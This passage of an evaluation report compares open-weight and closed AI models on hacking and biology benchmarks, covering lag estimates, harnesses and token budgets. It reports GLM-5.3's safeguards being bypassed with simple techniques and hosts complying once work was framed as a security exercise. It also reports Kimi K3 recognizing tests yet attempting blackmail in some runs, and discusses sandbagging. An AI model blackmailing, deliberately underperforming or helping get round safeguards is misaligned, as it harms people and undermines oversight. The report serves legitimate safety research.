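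Still, the conclusion is probably right for a model this size. Code World Model did worse than gpt-oss on almost every test, and malicious fine-tuning had not raised gpt-oss to High. The main doubt is about hacking, because a model specialized in code might gain more from extra training than gpt-oss did.

### GLM-5.3's scores

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, it published the model's high hacking scores and presented them as a reason for caution. Axios reported that the company had deliberately trained the model to find software flaws. The model improved even more at exploiting them, which Z.ai had not intended, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

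These scores come from Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | 39 of 869 | 130 of 869 | 247 of 869 | 293 of 869 |

Some news reports, including eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, attribute the Fable 5 scores to Claude Mythos 5.

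GLM-5.3 ranked first on CyberGym, but chance could easily explain its lead over Fable 5. The lead is about 11 tasks out of 1,507, and Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 through the test only once.

The rise on ExploitBench is far too large to dismiss in the same way. Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.2 matches the one from UK AISI and CAISI, and Japan's AI Safety Institute later found a similar rise. GLM-5.3 still trailed the two closed models by more than 20 percentage points.

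ExploitGym, which also tests exploit development, is harder to interpret. In *GLM-5.3*, the Italian technology company noze points out that Z.ai doesn't list the two closed models among those it ran, so their scores probably come from elsewhere. Z.ai also calculated the time limits from each model's typical writing speed, which was 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. noze takes this to mean that the models had equal token budgets. It could also mean that GLM-5.3 was able to write almost three times as much in the same calculated time. K3 would then have had about as many tokens in six hours as GLM-5.3 had in two. K3 solved 70 tasks in six hours and GLM-5.3 solved 105 in two, so GLM-5.3 would still be ahead, but by less than the two-hour scores of 105 and 36 suggest.

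GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all of the improvement to further training. This is strong evidence for testing what a model could become with more training. Anyone could already download GLM-5.2, and a group with Z.ai's skills, data and computing power might have produced similar gains from it. Few outsiders have those resources, and Z.ai may have spent far more than the attacker in OpenAI's study could. But the result shows that further training can improve a model by more than the tiny amount that hacking training improved gpt-oss.

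### The two-week delay

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia AI researcher who believed no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for such a delay. Concordia AI later wrote the open-weight framework with Z.ai, and the framework cites GLM-5.3 as a good example of a staged release.

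Z.ai said it had added screening for risky requests, monitoring of the model's work and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training comes with the download, and the company acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release.

The weights became public on August 28, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), though noze gives the date as August 25. The license lets people modify the model and use it commercially. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that Z.ai requires a security review only for organizations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service. This requirement gives Z.ai some influence over the largest hosting companies, but it does not prevent criminals from using a copy of the model.

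People began adapting the model almost immediately. By September 2, noze had counted about 94,000 downloads and several compressed versions that run on cheaper hardware. The model's size was still an obstacle, and KIberblick described its hardware requirements as brutal.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had warned on August 17 that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but the concern is reasonable given the ExploitBench result. Z.ai emphasized the benefits for defenders and said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws in open-source software.

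The delay gave Z.ai's partners time to use the model but gave the public little information. The model card has no results on refusals, biology or altered versions, and none from the extra two weeks of testing. CAISI's assessment came on September 17, about three weeks after the weights became public. Unless Z.ai tested an altered version privately, it fell short of the framework it co-wrote three months later, which treats such a test as necessary before an open-weight release.

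### Which developers publish such tests?

Z.ai had disclosed even less about the previous model, GLM-5.2. CAISI noted that the company reported no cyber benchmark results for it, and Z.ai apparently reported no safeguard results either. Z.ai published cyber scores for GLM-5.2 only two months later, as a comparison for GLM-5.3, after CAISI had already published its own results.

Other developers' disclosures are also uneven. Wallace and colleagues observed in 2025 that developers of earlier open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had mainly reported how often the released model refused unsafe requests. Reflection AI has since published detailed biology scores and refusal rates for Beam. Moonshot AI said that it had deliberately reduced hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it presumably measures that ability in some form. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral also release open-weight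 models, and their practices may differ.

Companies have more reason to publish some test results than others. A high score on finding software flaws is a warning, but it also shows customers that the model is good at programming. A test of how dangerous the model becomes after someone modifies it has no such commercial value, and the results could make the release harder to defend.

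## How soon did open models match closed models that had triggered safeguards?

In the clearest of the four cases, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.3-Codex on short hacking tasks about four months after OpenAI released the closed model with stronger safeguards. GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits after about five months, though it still scores lower on a broader index. In biology, no one appears to have run the most important tests on an open-weight model under the same conditions as for Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent, so the evidence gives only a rough limit on how long a match took.

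The times in the table run from the closed model's announcement to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

| Closed model | Open-weight model | Evidence | Time | Strength of the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 (biology) | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Similar to the later Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 months at most | Weak, because the two took no common test |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 (biology) | gpt-oss-120b as altered by OpenAI, August 2025 | Both similar to o3 on written tests | Under 1 month | Weak, and limited to written questions |
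| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 (cyber) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI's 70 separate hacking tasks | 4 months | Strong on short tasks only |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 (cyber) | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | ExploitBench | 5 months | Close, but not complete |

### GPT-5.3-Codex

AISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to both GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. CAISI, using different tasks, also found it level with Opus 4.6. Clark puts the lag behind Opus 4.6 at 4.3 months, and counting from GPT-5.3-Codex gives the same figure.

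The match does not extend to long attacks. On AISI's simulated company network, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 only up to step 11 of 32. A cyber range was one of the three tests behind OpenAI's High rating, so GLM-5.2 fell short on a skill that contributed to that rating.

Kimi K3 is a better candidate for a match on that skill. It completed the whole network in one of ten attempts when UK AISI and CAISI tested it in July 2026. The first model to do so was Mythos Preview in April, so K3 got further than any closed model from February was known to have. Its weights came out in late July, a little under six months after GPT-5.3-Codex.

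### Claude Mythos Preview

The test scores support a weaker claim than the one Anthropic made in September 2026, when Fasano and colleagues wrote that models as capable as Mythos Preview had arrived and gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 as the example.

GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own tests, while Mythos Preview had scored 57.2% in CAISI's. The real gap may be closer to six points than three, because GLM-5.2 scored three points higher with Z.ai's setup than with CAISI's. Even a six-point gap is much smaller than GLM-5.2's, which was about 36 points behind Mythos Preview in CAISI's tests. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws, but Z.ai's published overall score doesn't show how often GLM-5.3 got that far.

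*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) provides the best evidence on real software. Their team at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users of its Firefox browser. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack took at most 48 hours and cost about $1,000 in computing, although the whole project, including building the test environment, cost more than $100,000. On the newest versions, the attacks also depended on a separate flaw that nobody had made public. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27.

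According to Ament and colleagues, this kind of work used to require a lot of time and expertise, or special access to frontier models. But similar attempts on Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed. The researchers did not report giving Mythos Preview the same task, so the failure doesn't show that GLM-5.3 is the weaker model. An attack on the complete browser also has to get through defenses that ExploitBench leaves out.

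GLM-5.3 did less well at planning long attacks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models beginning with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released about eight months before GLM-5.3. An open-weight model can therefore be close to Mythos Preview in writing exploits but further behind in using them in an operation.

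Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI published in early November, may have closed more of the gap. Ament and colleagues thought early benchmark results suggested it was stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work. But those results came from Moonshot AI, which also says it deliberately reduced the model's hacking ability. Until there is an independent comparison with Mythos Preview, the evidence supports a near-match only in exploit development.

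### Epoch AI's six to seven months

Epoch AI's estimate of October 16, 2026 appears to contradict the five months in the table. It uses the Cyber ECI, a version of Epoch AI's capabilities index focused on cybersecurity. Barry took the best open-weight score and checked when the best closed models had scored about the same.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160, above GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and below GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165), both released in April. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had reached 171. GLM-5.3 was five points behind Mythos Preview, the same gap as between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Mantell and Stewart warn that some models' scores come from only a few tests, and that a gap of two or three points could easily change as more results come in.

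Much of the apparent contradiction comes from measuring the lag to different dates. Mantell and Stewart, counting back from October, describe GLM-5.3 as level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Its weights came out in late August, just under five months after Mythos Preview, the first of these closed models to outscore it, and less than six months after GPT-5.4, which it beat.

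Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, shows the effect with a single model. On a general index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind because no better open-weight model had appeared, even though no score had changed. The figure at release measures how long the closed developers' lead lasted, while Epoch AI set out to measure what the later figure captures, the age of the skills that anyone can download today.

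The way the lag is measured also makes it hard to compare the cyber estimate with Epoch AI's overall lag of four months for early 2026. The overall figure is an average over many days, including some just after a new open-weight release, when the lag is shortest. The cyber figure is for a single day, about seven weeks after the weights of GLM-5.3 came out. The difference between four months and six or seven is therefore not good evidence that open-weight models are weaker at hacking than at other work, though they may be.

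### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

A direct comparison with Claude Opus 4 isn't possible on two of SecureBio's laboratory tests, because Opus 4 refused most of the questions.

Later closed models allow an indirect comparison. The independent evaluation of Kimi K2.5 found that its dual-use ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. If those two closed models were at least as capable in biology as the models they replaced, an open-weight model had matched Opus 4 by January 2026, within eight months, and ChatGPT agent within about six. An open-weight model could have matched them earlier, but nobody seems to have made the same comparison for those available in autumn 2025.

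A more cautious reader could date the match to the release of GLM-5.2, 13 months after Opus 4 and 11 months after ChatGPT agent. The Next Web reported that SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the leading closed models of 2026, so it is unlikely to be below the closed models of mid-2025.

Written tests suggest a much shorter lag. OpenAI's altered version of gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on SecureBio's four tests, and ChatGPT agent had done no better than o3 on 15 hard virology questions. OpenAI released gpt-oss 19 days after the agent. DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model from May 2025, scored only a few points lower. By these scores, open-weight models were already close behind when OpenAI gave the agent its High rating.

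This chain of comparisons is weak because it uses a third model to link results on different questions. It also leaves out what was new about the two closed models. ChatGPT agent's gain over o3 came on ten questions that required thorough literature searches, and no open-weight model seems to have a published score on those. No open-weight model appears to have gone through the planning trial that Anthropic ran for Opus 4, either.

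### One model with several lags

DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in April 2026, and evaluators have placed it anywhere from two to eight months behind.

| What the comparison covers | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that DeepSeek chose, as CAISI interpreted them | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| AISI's separate hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| CAISI's tests in five subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
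| AISI's simulated company network | None, since V4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The last figure is only a minimum, and the five-month figure is imprecise because Clark places V4 somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on the separate tasks. GPT-5 was three months older than Opus 4.5, so if V4 was closer to GPT-5, its lag on those tasks was closer to eight months, and two of the estimates would agree.

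Some of the spread reflects real differences between skills. More than half of AISI's 70 tasks need no more than three years of security experience, and they can be solved one at a time. CAISI used harder hacking puzzles and estimated that V4 would solve 32% of them, compared with 46% for Opus 4.6. V4's share was the same as that of GPT-5.4 mini, a small and inexpensive closed model. The simulated network also requires a model to keep a plan going over many steps.

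The lag depends on what an attacker wants from the model. Someone who needs help with one difficult step could get from V4 roughly what the best closed models offered five months earlier, but someone who wants a model to run an entire attack would have been further behind. Readers also can't use a single lag figure to predict when an open-weight model will match the next closed model that receives stronger protections, unless the figure comes from tests of the skill that led to those protections.

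### Why an equal score is not an equal risk

Developers rarely set a threshold at a particular score. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as High and its predecessor as below High, although it reported no material change between the two on capture-the-flag tasks. An open-weight model could therefore match GPT-5.3-Codex on such tasks and still resemble the predecessor. GLM-5.2 may be an example, since it stalled on the simulated network.

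Developers can also make different release decisions about models with similar capabilities. Ho (2026) notes in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that some observers consider GPT-5.5 to be on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, though OpenAI released it more widely. CAISI's results support this view on hacking puzzles but not on exploit development. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview as widely as OpenAI released GPT-5.5, an open-weight model that matched Mythos Preview's scores would have been just as dangerous but attracted less attention.

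Similar scores don't show that two models are equally capable if the test is too hard or too easy for both. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex and GLM-5.2 both solved none of the CyScenarioBench scenarios, but many much weaker models would also solve none. Written biology questions have the opposite problem, because many open-weight and closed models now beat the experts on them and differ by only a few points.

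These two problems mean that a matched score can exaggerate the risk, but it can also understate the risk because it leaves out safeguards. CAISI measured the closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, so its scores describe what the developer and a few approved users could get from them. An open-weight model with an equal score offers that capability to everyone. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on the protected Claude models they tested. Ament and colleagues met no refusals from any company hosting GLM-5.3, including Z.ai, after describing their work as a security exercise.

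By the time an open-weight model catches up with a closed model, defenders have had months to fix the flaws that the closed model could find. The same capability may then do less damage than it would have when the closed model appeared, depending on how well defenders have used the time.

### The lag as preparation time

AISI describes the lag as a preparation period, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get models with similar skills but without the safeguards. AISI considers this period of four to seven months short. It points to advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which has urged organizations to invest in basic security measures and AI-assisted defenses.

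Mythos Preview is the best test of the idea so far. Anthropic announced it on April 7, 2026, and the weights of GLM-5.3 came out 143 days later, if the August 28 release date is right. In the meantime, the organizations with access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. That is a considerable benefit from restricted access, though Anthropic is reporting on its own program, and somebody still has to write a fix for each flaw and get it to users.

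The Firefox results show that defenders can run out of time while delivering an update. Attackers can learn from each published fix where the old version is weak, and GLM-5.3 needed as little as 12 hours to turn a fix into a working attack. Publishing more fixes therefore gives attackers more clues, and a defender who delivers an update slowly may help an attacker who hadn't known about the flaw. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and shortening the delay before release. They say even the weekly updates that Firefox and Chrome already ship may be too slow.

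Many organizations also have less time to prepare than the lag between closed and open-weight models. Only about 50 received Mythos Preview at first, and the rest depended on them to fix shared software. Official confirmation of a match comes too late to serve as a warning. The government results on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 appeared only after anyone could download the models. Defenders therefore have to start preparing when a closed model shows the skill.

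A constant lag can also provide less protection as progress speeds up. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI shortened its estimate of the doubling time for cyber capability from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. If capability is measured by the length of task a model can complete, an open-weight model four months behind the best closed models could handle tasks about 71% as long as theirs at the slower rate, but only 55% as long at the faster one. At the faster rate, the same four-month lag would give defenders with the best closed models a larger advantage, but those models would also gain more new skills that defenders have to prepare for.

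### Will the next lag be similar?

AISI found in July that the gap had narrowed, but warned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The Decoder reported that both models had substantially exceeded even the faster trend, and that it was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a one-time jump.

A forecast that spring of when an open-weight model would match GPT-5.5 would have been uncertain, because closed models' recent rate of progress had varied so much. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both came out in April, but V4 scored 800 points overall in CAISI's tests and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. With that 460-point gap, V4 would succeed about 14% of the time on a task that GPT-5.5 solves 70% of the time. Closed models had gained about 200 points in the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, and then about 260 in under three months from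 Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.5. An open-weight developer starting from V4 would have needed 14 months to reach GPT-5.5 at the first pace and less than five at the second.

In hacking, the result was closer to the faster outcome. Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores for building exploits within about two months, using the same base model. Epoch AI's review had put Mythos Preview's exploit skills about seven months ahead of the trend. If that is right, GLM-5.3 came close to matching them sooner than the earlier trend would have predicted for closed models. But this one case doesn't show that open models will generally catch up so quickly. Further training may have brought out skills that GLM-5.2 already nearly had, and the next jump could require a larger base model or more computing power than open-weight developers can afford.

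Developers' decisions will also affect how long the next lag lasts. Moonshot AI's attempt to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro could lengthen the lag in cyber skills while the general lag continues to shrink.

The lag also varies by developer. On the index Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release in November, while Amazon's Ergo, released four weeks later, was 175 days behind. Attackers can choose the better model, so defenders should plan for the shortest plausible lag, not the average.

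## Why might outside tests underestimate open models?

An outside test measures how a model performed in one setup, and other users can get better results from the same weights. For open-weight models, the largest measured losses come from refusals to answer openly dangerous questions. In long hacking tasks, the harness and the token budget matter most. The choice of hosting software usually changes a score by only a few points, though a hidden fault can lower it by more than 15.

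Elicitation is the work an evaluator does to bring out a model's best performance. AISI did no elicitation specifically for the open-weight models in its July comparison, and says its setup "likely slightly underestimates" them. An evaluator comparing many models usually gives them all the same setup, while someone with one model and one goal can spend weeks adjusting prompts and tools.

CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, harness and token budget. A weak setup understates what an attacker could do with either open-weight or closed models, so it makes the measured lag between them too long only if it lowers open-weight models' scores more.

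### Refusals and filters

Counting refusals as failures probably lowered open-weight models' hacking scores only slightly. CAISI left the models' trained refusals in place in its capability tests, but GLM-5.2 never refused CAISI's exploit-development tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's short tasks, mainly those that involved working out what a program does without its source code, but it complied when AISI asked again a few times.

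Refusals can lower scores much more in biology. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on OpenAI's questions about biological threats, but it is a fairly cautious model and those questions were openly dangerous. Open-weight models refuse so few questions on SecureBio's written tests that refusals can't have lowered their scores there by much.

A hosting company's filter can have the same effect as a refusal. In Agarwal's audit of Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's filter returned empty answers to 93.1% of questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. A tester who counted empty answers as wrong would have given K3 at most about 7% on those questions. Agarwal reports a score of 88.9%, presumably from the audit's other host, which had no filter.

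The filter's effect is plausible, but readers cannot check K3's 88.9% because its answers to individual WMDP questions are not public. Some refusal rates in Agarwal's appendix also disagree with those in the main text. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are easier to verify. Its provider's filter blocked 757 of the 1,273 questions, and the model got 65.1% of the rest right. Counting the blocked questions as wrong gives the overall score of 26.4% that Agarwal reports.

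As the Sonnet result shows, counting refusals as failures can lower closed models' scores more than open models'. In *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate environments in text, four Claude models accounted for all 3,696 provider refusals, and each refusal counted as a failure. Leaving refusals out isn't fair either, because the questions a model agrees to answer may be easier or harder than the rest. To measure capability, an evaluator has to switch off the filters on closed models, as CAISI did, and run open-weight models without filters.

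### Hosting, compression and prompts

Anyone can run an open-weight model, and hosts often compress the weights by storing each number less precisely, which saves memory but can lower quality. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that some hosts may do this without saying so.

CAISI avoided this uncertainty by downloading GLM-5.2 and running it on its own cloud servers. It used a compressed version with 8 bits per number instead of 16, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users. To check for faults, CAISI repeated two of Z.ai's published tests, GPQA Diamond and the mathematics test AIME 2026, and reproduced the company's results. It had checked DeepSeek V4 Pro the same way, but only with GPQA Diamond.

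This is good evidence against a serious fault, but both tests use short-answer questions. A small loss of quality that hardly shows on a single question could matter more over hundreds of steps, and CAISI did not report a comparable check on a long task.

For mathematics, Z.ai recommends prompting the model for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. GLM-5.2 lost 5–10% without this prompt, which is a large drop for a model close to a perfect score. If its chance of solving a problem fell from 97% to 90%, its odds of success would fall from about 32 to 1 to 9 to 1. On CAISI's scale, that is a drop of about 220 points, more than the 199 points that separated DeepSeek V4 Pro from Claude Opus 4.6. The effect on the overall score would be much smaller, since mathematics is only one of several subjects. But an evaluator who hadn't read Z.ai's instructions would have had no reason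 to suspect a problem, because 90% looks like a good score.

Studies of hosting find a small typical effect and a few large ones:

- *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) compared programs for running models. With each program's default settings, scores for the same model on the same test had an average standard deviation of about two percentage points.
- *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services offering gpt-oss-120b. The best and worst were 4.8 points apart on a combined score and 9.5 points apart on AIME 2025, a mathematics test with so few problems that chance may explain part of the gap.
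- In *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), a small DeepSeek model scored 78.5% with the reference software and 61.9% with Ollama, a popular program for running models at home. Hidden changes to the prompt or to how the program generates text explained several of the largest gaps. For example, Ollama added an extra marker at the start of the text even when told to leave the prompt alone.

Large score losses are usually avoidable, and CAISI's check would probably catch a 16-point loss. AISI ran the open-weight models it tested through outside providers and did not describe a similar check in its comparison, so its scores are more exposed to this problem.

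Hosting can also limit which tests an evaluator runs. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted, and K3's combined cyber score comes from ExploitBench alone. That makes K3's score less certain than the other models' scores, which cover more tasks and more kinds of hacking.

### Token budgets

A model that runs out of tokens fails even if it was about to succeed. Long tasks use the most tokens, so a fixed limit cuts them off first. AISI found that no model could complete "The Last Ones" with a limit below 30 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that progress on its cyber ranges rose by a roughly constant amount each time the token limit grew by the same factor, with no sign of leveling off.

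Even the 100 million tokens that AISI allows on this range leave less room for new work than they seem to, because a model typically uses tokens to reread its earlier work at every step. AISI estimates that a full run with DeepSeek V4 Pro costs $1.19. At the prices CAISI listed in May, 100 million tokens would have cost $174 if they were all new input, but only $1.45 if the model had already read them all, so nearly all of the budget must have gone to rereading.

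Token limits that count reread text put wordy models at a disadvantage. If a model adds 2,000 tokens per step and rereads all earlier text each time, it reaches a limit of 100 million tokens after about 316 steps, having produced about 630,000 tokens of new text. A model that adds 4,000 tokens per step reaches the limit after about 223 steps. AISI's harness reduces the problem by condensing earlier text during long runs, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

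Time limits can also make tests underestimate open models. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a test of hacking agents, stops each task after two hours. Lee and Brumley point out that on another test with a two-hour limit, some models got about eight times as many turns as others. An open-weight model on a slow server could lose many of its turns regardless of its skill.

The measured effect of larger token budgets varies by task and depends on how well the model uses the extra tokens. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks needed more than 10 million tokens, and success on software tasks rose by about 25% when the limit went from one million to ten million. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), an unnamed model hit its limit on 81% of the hacking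 puzzles it failed, but a much larger budget hardly improved its score, probably because the model wasn't using its tokens productively.

Token budgets probably explain little of the lag on short tasks, because open-weight models matched the same closed models under AISI's much higher limit of 50 million tokens. Their effect on long attacks is less certain. *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, a summary of work by AISI and Irregular, reports that models released after November 2025 benefit from far larger budgets than older ones do. If this is true of K3 and GLM-5.2, a higher limit would raise their scores, but it would also help the newest closed models.

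### The harness

The harness determines which tools a model has, what it sees of its earlier work and what happens when it stops too soon. Closed models often have one built for them. In *AgentCyberRange*, GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and Claude Opus 4.7 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Kimi K2.6 also ran in its developer's tool, but DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1 had no such tool, so they ran in Claude Code. This may not have been much of a handicap, since GLM-5.1's developer, Z.ai, also used Claude Code for the score it submitted to the CyberGym leaderboard, according to noze.

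Lee and Brumley measured the effect of one small change, which was to have their harness send automatic reminders. These remind a model to submit its work if it hasn't done so for 50 turns, to focus on the most promising goal once it has used three-quarters of its turns, and to continue if it stops early. The table shows for how many of the 41 flaws each model gained access to memory inside V8's protected area.

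| Model | Without reminders | With reminders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 8 |
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 3 | 3 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 0 | 3 |

Without reminders, Kimi K2.6 seemed unable to reach this stage. But the same reminders halved Gemini's result, partly because connection errors ended more of its runs early. No single harness suits every model, and adding reminders helped a closed model most.

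Models can also score higher when tested in their developer's own tool. On Lee and Brumley's leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 29% in the standard harness, 34% with reminders, 33% in OpenAI's Codex and 41% in Codex with reminders. That 12-point range is larger than the eight-point gap between Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 in UK AISI and CAISI's tests.

GLM-5.2 has two government scores on ExploitBench: 21.4% from CAISI and 24% from the joint assessment of K3 later that month. The evaluators don't explain the difference. CAISI's score has a standard error of 0.9 points, and if the other score is about as precise, chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly one time in 20. A small change in the setup is a plausible explanation, but chance can't be ruled out. Z.ai, which developed the model and knows it best, reported 24.4%, so the outside scores were at most about three points lower.

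Closed models' scores depend even more on the setup. With reminders on, Claude Mythos Preview scored 69% in Lee and Brumley's version of the test and 57.2% in CAISI's, while GPT-5.5 scored 34% and 40.7%. Mythos Preview led by 35 points in the first version and 16.5 in the second. The evaluators may have counted repeated runs differently, but the gap between two models in a single setup is only a rough estimate.

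### Lebovic's ten scenarios

The best evidence that standard tests rank open-weight models too low comes from Noah Lebovic, who writes about security and AI on the blog *Dual Use*. Lebovic's test has ten scenarios in which a model must find and exploit a flaw that Lebovic's team discovered in real software. One is an account takeover at a major American bank. The flaws aren't public, so a model can't have memorized them.

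Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, reports that GLM-5.1 outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model about two months older. On AISI's short tasks, however, the next version, GLM-5.2, only matched Opus 4.6. GLM-5.1 still lagged behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in Lebovic's ranking. The ranking is based on only ten scenarios, so one or two lucky runs could change the order.

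Four days later, *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (Lebovic, 2026) added results for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model did worse than GLM-5.1 overall but approached the scenarios differently. With the better of their two results counted for each scenario, the two models together matched Opus 4.7.

This comparison gives the pair twice as many tokens, and running Opus 4.7 twice might also have raised its best score. Lebovic considers it fair because cost limits most users more than tokens do. One pass through the scenarios cost $3.57 with V4 Pro and $129.24 with Opus 4.7, so an attacker could run V4 Pro 36 times for the price of one Opus pass. The attacker also doesn't need to know in advance which model will succeed, because a working exploit is easy to recognize.

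A source code review by the security company SRLabs suggests the same thing. In *Beyond Fable*, four models together reported 53 categories of flaw, but only two categories appeared in all four models' results. SRLabs didn't confirm that every reported flaw was real, so some of the variety may come from models raising different false alarms.

Government tests score models one at a time, so they would miss the gain from using models together. That gain is probably largest in searching for flaws, where each model can look in different places. Using two models would help less in a long attack if both tend to lose track of the operation.

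### Models that recognize a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave more cautiously than it would in ordinary use, which would distort tests of what it is willing to do. It could also, in principle, do badly on purpose, which would distort tests of capability.

Agarwal's audit provides some evidence on willingness. In scenarios that gave Kimi K3 a reason to blackmail someone, leak information or let someone die, the model often wrote that it was in a test. Agarwal found such a statement in all 100 transcripts coded by hand, and two AI judges found it in 93 and 73 of them. But 42 of the transcripts named the published study that the scenarios came from. K3 had probably seen descriptions of that study in training, so these results don't show that it would recognize an unfamiliar test.

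Whether K3 recognized a test also doesn't explain its behavior well. On the host without a filter, K3 recognized the blackmail test 91% of the time and still attempted blackmail in about a quarter of runs. It recognized the leaking test only 36% of the time and never leaked anything.

None of this shows that K3 or any other open-weight model has deliberately failed a dangerous-capability test. Hacking puzzles are obviously tests, and models solve many of them anyway. Evaluators can check an open-weight model for hidden ability by training it further on the task, since a model that had deliberately underperformed would probably improve quickly. OpenAI's extra hacking training hardly improved gpt-oss, so that model probably had little hidden ability. For now, the possibility that open-weight models recognize tests is a minor concern for their capability scores and a more serious one for tests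 of how they behave.

### How much would better testing narrow the gap?

GPT-5.5's exploit-development results give a rough idea of how much a better harness might raise GLM-5.2's score. With reminders on in both harnesses, GPT-5.5 scored seven points higher in Codex than in the standard harness. CAISI already used reminders with GLM-5.2. If a harness built for GLM-5.2 also added seven points, the higher of the model's two government scores would rise to 31%, still below Claude Opus 4.8's 38% and Mythos Preview's 57%. The closed models might also improve in better harnesses.

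GLM-5.2's weakness in long attacks can't be due only to AISI's setup, because Irregular found the same weakness when it ran different tests on a self-hosted copy of the model.

On shorter tasks, Lebovic's results suggest that the lag could be a month or two less than the four months AISI measured. This is only a rough estimate from ten scenarios, but it fits AISI's view that it slightly underestimated the open-weight models.

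### Why the error grows after release

People keep finding better ways to use a model after its test results are published. They write new harnesses, share prompts and train modified versions. Falling prices also let them afford more attempts. In Lebovic's test, for example, GLM-5.1 became more useful when DeepSeek released V4 Pro, even though GLM-5.1 had not changed.

Further training can add much more, as Z.ai showed when it turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 without changing the base model.

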